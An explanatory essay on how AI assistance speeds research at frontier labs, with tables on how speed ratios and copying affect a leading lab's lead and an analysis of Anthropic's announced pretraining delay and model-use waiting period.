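Organisations have bottlenecks too. If coding takes half of a researcher's week and AI makes it instant, the researcher gets through the week's work only twice as fast, because meetings, decisions and waiting for experiments still take up the other half. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers it very unlikely that AI helped as much as having employees do everything four times as fast, including thinking and attending meetings, which is one possible reading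 of an earlier fourfold figure.

Self-reports can also be badly wrong. Kwa points out that AI may write wordier code, or code too low in value for anyone to have bothered writing before. In a trial covering February to June 2025, METR found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers 20% slower. METR (2026) reported in February that a newer trial with better tools gave an unreliable result because many developers refused to work without AI. METR (2026) also criticised a staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports for its small sample and its framing. METR's finding that progress roughly doubled draws on the models' measured performance as well as on self-reports.

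### Two labs six months apart

How much faster the leader must be depends on how quickly it loses its advantage. Suppose it starts six months ahead, meaning the follower would need six months to reach the leader's present position. If the leader's research is 1.2 times as fast, it does 14.4 months' worth of the follower's work in a year and gains 2.4 months, compared with 12 months if its research is twice as fast. The table also shows what happens if the follower makes up half of each year's starting lead by copying methods, hiring staff and using distillation.

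| Time | 1.2× speed, no copying | 2× speed, no copying | 1.2× speed, half copied | 2× speed, half copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| After 1 year | 8.4 | 18 | 5.4 | 15 |
| After 2 years | 10.8 | 30 | 5.1 | 19.5 |
| After 3 years | 13.2 | 42 | 5.0 | 21.8 |

With copying, the 1.2-fold speed advantage isn't quite enough, and the lead shrinks from six months and settles at 4.8. The leader needs a 1.25-fold advantage to stay six months ahead. A twofold advantage lengthens the lead towards two years, far longer than any lead since GPT-4.

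The estimates for Anthropic suggest a ratio between these two. If AI sped up Anthropic's progress 1.2-fold in May 2026 and 1.7-fold in November, a lab six months behind would have had only the 1.2-fold speedup in November. The ratio of the two speedups is about 1.4, which would extend a six-month lead to about eight months in a year, even if the lab behind copied half of it. The lead would compound if the ratio rose as the lead grew.

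But nothing so far shows that OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, is working at the slower rate. OpenAI took first place on Epoch AI's index in September 2026 and released GPT-6.2 Astra within weeks of Anthropic's Fable 5.2, so it may have sped up its research about as much as Anthropic has. A leader might also be further ahead internally than its releases suggest.

### Anthropic delays its next model

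Anthropic's decisions in November 2026 give some idea of how much a leader thinks it can slow down and still stay ahead. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. He explained, in a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, that Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend) and the security of its weights. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

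Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that it will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

The delay has so little effect mainly because research continues. Anthropic can keep testing methods and improving its existing models, and the run that starts in January can use whatever its researchers discover in the meantime. Chips reserved for the run could do other work. The lab mostly loses the help that the next model would have given its researchers during those six weeks. As an illustration, not Lifland's calculation, if that model would have sped up their work by 6%, the loss is 6% of 42 days, or about two and a half days.

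Waiting before using new models for research has a larger effect, because the delay recurs with every model and slows work on the next. Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first. Lifland gives these median estimates for waits that labs apply throughout the period of rapid progress:

| Wait before each new model can help with AI research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
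|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

A 14-day wait also reduces the leader's head start. If a lab could normally use a model internally for 60 days before releasing it, the wait would take away nearly a quarter of that time.

The pretraining delay may hurt Anthropic more in the market than in research. A six-week delay to its next model would be almost as long as the typical leading model has kept first place. The effect could be smaller, since a commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on post-training anyway. Better security also protects the new model's weights from theft whenever it arrives, so the safety benefit doesn't depend only on delaying capabilities.

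A leader can therefore delay a training run for a few weeks without losing much of its research lead, but it would lose more of it by slowing the research itself. If only one lab adopted a 60- to 90-day wait and lost two months of progress as a result, it would give up most of what it gains in a year from a 1.2-fold speed advantage. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. Amodei estimates that this lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months.

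Trying to stay ahead may shorten the time available. Amodei argues that the leading lab has the most influence over how safely others behave, but concedes that being ahead accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's effort to lead pushes its rivals to race too, and that Anthropic could set an example from second place. A waiting period that applied to every lab would shrink the leader's lead less than waiting alone, because its rivals would lose time as well.
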